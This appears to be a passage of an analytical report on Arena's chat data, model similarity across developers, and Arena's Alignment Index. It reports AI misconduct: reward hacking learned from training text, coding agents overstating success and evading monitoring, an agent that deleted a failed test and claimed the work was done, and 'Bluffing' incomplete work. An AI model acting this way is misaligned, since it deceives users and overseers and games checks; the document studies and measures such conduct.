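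The experiment has important limits. The models were small, the team trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is much easier to study than real conduct. The post-training also left out reinforcement learning with checkable answers, which leading developers now use heavily.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a related result. After researchers trained a model on documents about reward hacking, the model started to reward hack, exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task.

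Arena logs differ from the documents in these experiments. Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents for each matching scenario, and the documents explained why the AI had acted as it did. A typical Arena conversation is about something else, such as a cover letter or a bug, and any rudeness is incidental.

The amounts of text also differ. The team added about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic text. If mistreatment is as frequent and the messages are as long as in the early logs, a million Arena exchanges would contain only about 3 million tokens of users mistreating a model and the model replying. Arena's whole archive of 700 million conversations might contain about 2 billion such tokens, but no developer is known to have the whole archive.

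Developers usually use Arena data in fine-tuning, where the model learns to write the reply and a user's insult serves only as context. But Arena has published some of its conversations, and if a developer includes these in its initial training text, the model also learns to predict the insult.

A more direct test would be to fine-tune one model on conversations in which users mistreat the chatbot and another on polite versions of the same conversations, then compare how each responds to rude and polite users. The result would depend heavily on the chatbot's replies in the training data, because patient replies to abuse could teach the model patience, while grovelling replies could teach it to give in.

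### Reasons to remove hostile messages and reasons to keep them

Much of the published concern about this kind of data is about safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that a model may misbehave if it learns from its training text that powerful AI tends to misbehave. The paper considers filtering out such text, but notes that this could make AI less useful for research on preventing the problem. However, the paper is concerned with predictions of AI misbehaviour, and hostile chats contain few of those.

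Some people also see abuse of AI as a possible welfare problem. In August 2025, Anthropic let two Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models' welfare matters. That measure concerned the model in the conversation. A log of the abuse would raise a further welfare question only if training on it could leave a successor model worse off, and there is no accepted way to measure that.

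Other researchers want to keep this material. LMSYS-Chat-1M and ToxicChat include unsafe and hostile messages so that developers can build better safeguards. Tice and colleagues also cite studies in which toxic text in the initial training data helped models learn what to avoid and made them safer in the end.

These views are easier to reconcile than they look, since a developer can keep the hostile messages and write new replies to them.

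### How similar different developers' models are

Discussion of the last claim usually starts with *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which studied more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from WildChat, such as writing a motto or a short advertisement. It measured how similar in meaning the answers were, with a maximum score of 1.

Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection averaged between 0.1 and 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from a Chinese and an American company, averaged 0.81. Asked to advertise the same line of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and used several other identical phrases.

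The comparison with random pairs makes the models look more alike than they are, because two answers to the same request share a topic and vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of these pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained.

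Neither team compared the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Many people would probably say the same. The answers about time were also among the least varied of the 12 topics the team tried. Changing the prompt made the answers more varied, so at least some of the similarity is easy to undo.

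Shared mistakes are usually better evidence of a common cause than shared good answers, because there are many ways to be wrong. In *Just Ask*, for example, models from unrelated developers wrongly named OpenAI, DeepSeek or Anthropic as their maker. Multiple-choice tests allow a more precise check. If two models guess independently and both get a four-option question wrong, they will choose the same wrong option a third of the time. A much higher rate suggests a common cause, although one wrong option may just be more plausible than the others.

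### Other explanations for the similarity

Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open. They suggest that developers may share sources of data or train on text that other models wrote. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Common web text | The models are already similar before post-training |
| Imitation of another developer's model | The new model has the other model's peculiar mistakes |
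| Similar training methods | Models are similar even when their data differ |
| The same hired annotators | Customers of the same annotation company have similar models |
| Arena data | Models of developers that used it are especially similar on Arena's kind of prompt |

The existing studies weren't designed to separate these possible causes. Jiang and colleagues found the similarity using requests from WildChat, so their results aren't evidence that Arena in particular causes it.

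Models can also resemble each other for several reasons at once. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on Arena prompts paired with new answers from GLM-5, a Chinese model. If Nemotron now resembles GLM-5, the main reason would be that it learned to imitate GLM-5's answers, even though the prompts came from Arena.

Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each answer or pair of answers, and found that reward models matched human ratings less well where people's tastes differed. An Arena battle normally has one vote, so developers can't tell whether other people would have disagreed. If two developers train reward models on such votes, both models might learn a single standard for questions on which the public is divided.

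Hired annotators are probably a bigger common source than Arena. Companies such as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI supply people who help developers with post-training. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), Mercor's annualized revenue passed $1 billion earlier in 2026, about ten times Arena's. Revenue is only a rough guide to influence, but a study of similarity between models that left out these companies could easily attribute their effect to Arena.

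### Larger logs, unusual users and checkable answers

The most serious objection is that the largest developers have far more conversations from their own chat services. Suppose Arena supplies only 1% of a developer's prompts. Even if insults are ten times as common on Arena as in the developer's other prompts, Arena would supply only 9% of the insults, and the correlation from the earlier calculation would fall to 0.01. A researcher would have to test more than 75,000 kinds of message to detect a correlation that small. Training on Arena prompts probably does very little to make these companies' models alike.

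Direct comparisons with competitors' answers are the part of Arena's data that a large developer would find hardest to replace, because its own logs don't normally contain them. The Next Web reports that Angelopoulos told TechCrunch that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as the annotation companies, which suggests that developers buy its evaluations partly to improve their models. Smaller developers without popular chat services have more reason to use Arena's prompts as well.

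Arena's users are unrepresentative. If several developers use their conversations without giving them less weight for this reason, the developers' models will all lean towards the habits of the same unusual group. A sensible developer would give the conversations less weight, which would limit Arena's influence, but developers may not do so in practice.

Training on mathematics and code weakens the case further, because a program can test the answers and users' opinions don't matter much. A growing share of post-training works this way. But no program can determine the right reply to "You're useless. I hope they delete you." To teach a model tone, patience and honesty with a difficult user, developers still need examples, written principles or somebody's judgment. The argument about Arena mostly concerns these behaviours, so this objection weakens it less than it would weaken a general claim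 about the model's abilities.

### The pull of a shared target

Two developers' models can also become more alike without the developers sharing any conversations, if both choose models by Arena score. Singh and colleagues point out that benchmarks influence research directions and funding as well as showing which methods work. Companies cite Arena ranks when they launch models, so even a developer with billions of its own conversations has a reason to care about its score.

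The earlier calculation for private variants gives a sense of how strong this pull could be. Suppose a developer tests ten variants whose true strengths have a standard deviation of 20 points, with measurement errors of 10. If a trait such as agreeableness has a correlation of 0.3 with true strength, picking the top scorer will on average raise that trait by

0.3 × 1.54 × 20 / √(20² + 10²) ≈ 0.41

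standard deviations, measured among that developer's variants. A second developer that did the same would get a similar shift without having any data in common with the first.

Models from different developers can all become more agreeable without converging. If one developer's models start out more agreeable than another's and both shift by the same amount, the gap stays the same. They would converge if voters preferred a particular level of agreeableness and disliked anything above or below it. They would also converge if the developer with the lower score made bigger changes to catch up. Researchers would therefore need to measure the differences between developers over time, as well as whether all models are becoming more agreeable.

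The shared target therefore answers the objection about larger logs better than any claim about training data does. It also applies even if hostile messages never enter the training set. If impatient voters reward models that give in to insults, every developer that selects models by score has a reason to release such a model.

### The Alignment Index as a test case

In October 2026, Arena made models' conduct a target for developers with its Alignment Index, which covers 27 models and more than 90,000 agent sessions. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on Arena's latest funding round, lists three kinds of misconduct that the index looks for: doing things the user didn't ask for, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and falsely reporting that a task is finished.

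Real sessions have an advantage over fixed tests because a model may behave better than usual when it recognises a test. IT之家 reports that Arena made this argument when it announced the funding and described itself as the neutral third party that the world needs.

In the preliminary ranking, several OpenAI models were near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth. Small differences in rank may not mean much. Each model would have about 3,300 sessions if they were spread evenly, and serious misconduct seems to be rare. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) found severe cases of overstated success in about 2% of sessions and severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the tests had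 been converted.

At a rate of 2%, a model with 3,300 sessions would have about 66 cases. Another model with as many sessions and a rate of 2.5% would have about 83, and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. If Arena also counts milder misconduct, it will have more cases and more precise rates, but will have to make more judgment calls about what qualifies as misconduct.

Arena's neutrality is harder to assess. It sells evaluations to companies whose models it ranks, including OpenAI. Customers pay for what they use, so a company that dislikes its results can buy less. But the high ranks of OpenAI's models aren't evidence of bias, because OpenAI may have done well on merit. Arena also has a strong commercial reason to protect its reputation, since developers would have little use for a ranking that nobody trusted.

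Arena assigns models at random in Agent Mode, which helps because developers can't arrange for their models to get easier users. But random assignment doesn't determine what Arena counts as a false report of success. Outsiders could check how Arena makes that judgment if it published its grading instructions, its graders' error rates and a sample of graded sessions. Arena could also disclose which ranked companies are its customers and whether any saw their results early.

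The index could be good for users even if it makes models more alike. It would be a clear improvement if every developer trained its agents to stop claiming that unfinished work was done. But agents from different developers could also come to share the problems that the grader fails to detect. If it missed deleted tests, for example, developers that optimised for the index would have no reason to stop their agents from deleting tests, and several companies' agents could end up doing so.

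Arena's own measures can also conflict. Its agent leaderboard rewards praise from users, but users may praise an agent that presents incomplete work as finished if they don't notice what is missing. Arena calls this behaviour "Bluffing" and says it is rarer than openly leaving part of a job unfinished, but more consequential. A developer that optimised only for praise could make its model bluff more, while one that optimised for the Alignment Index would try to make it bluff less.

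Developers have other ways to measure conduct, which should reduce the influence of any single ranking. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes the company's use of fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployment, and adversarial audits. A large developer can use these to catch problems that Arena's graders miss. Smaller developers may have little besides the public index, so they are more likely to miss the same problems.
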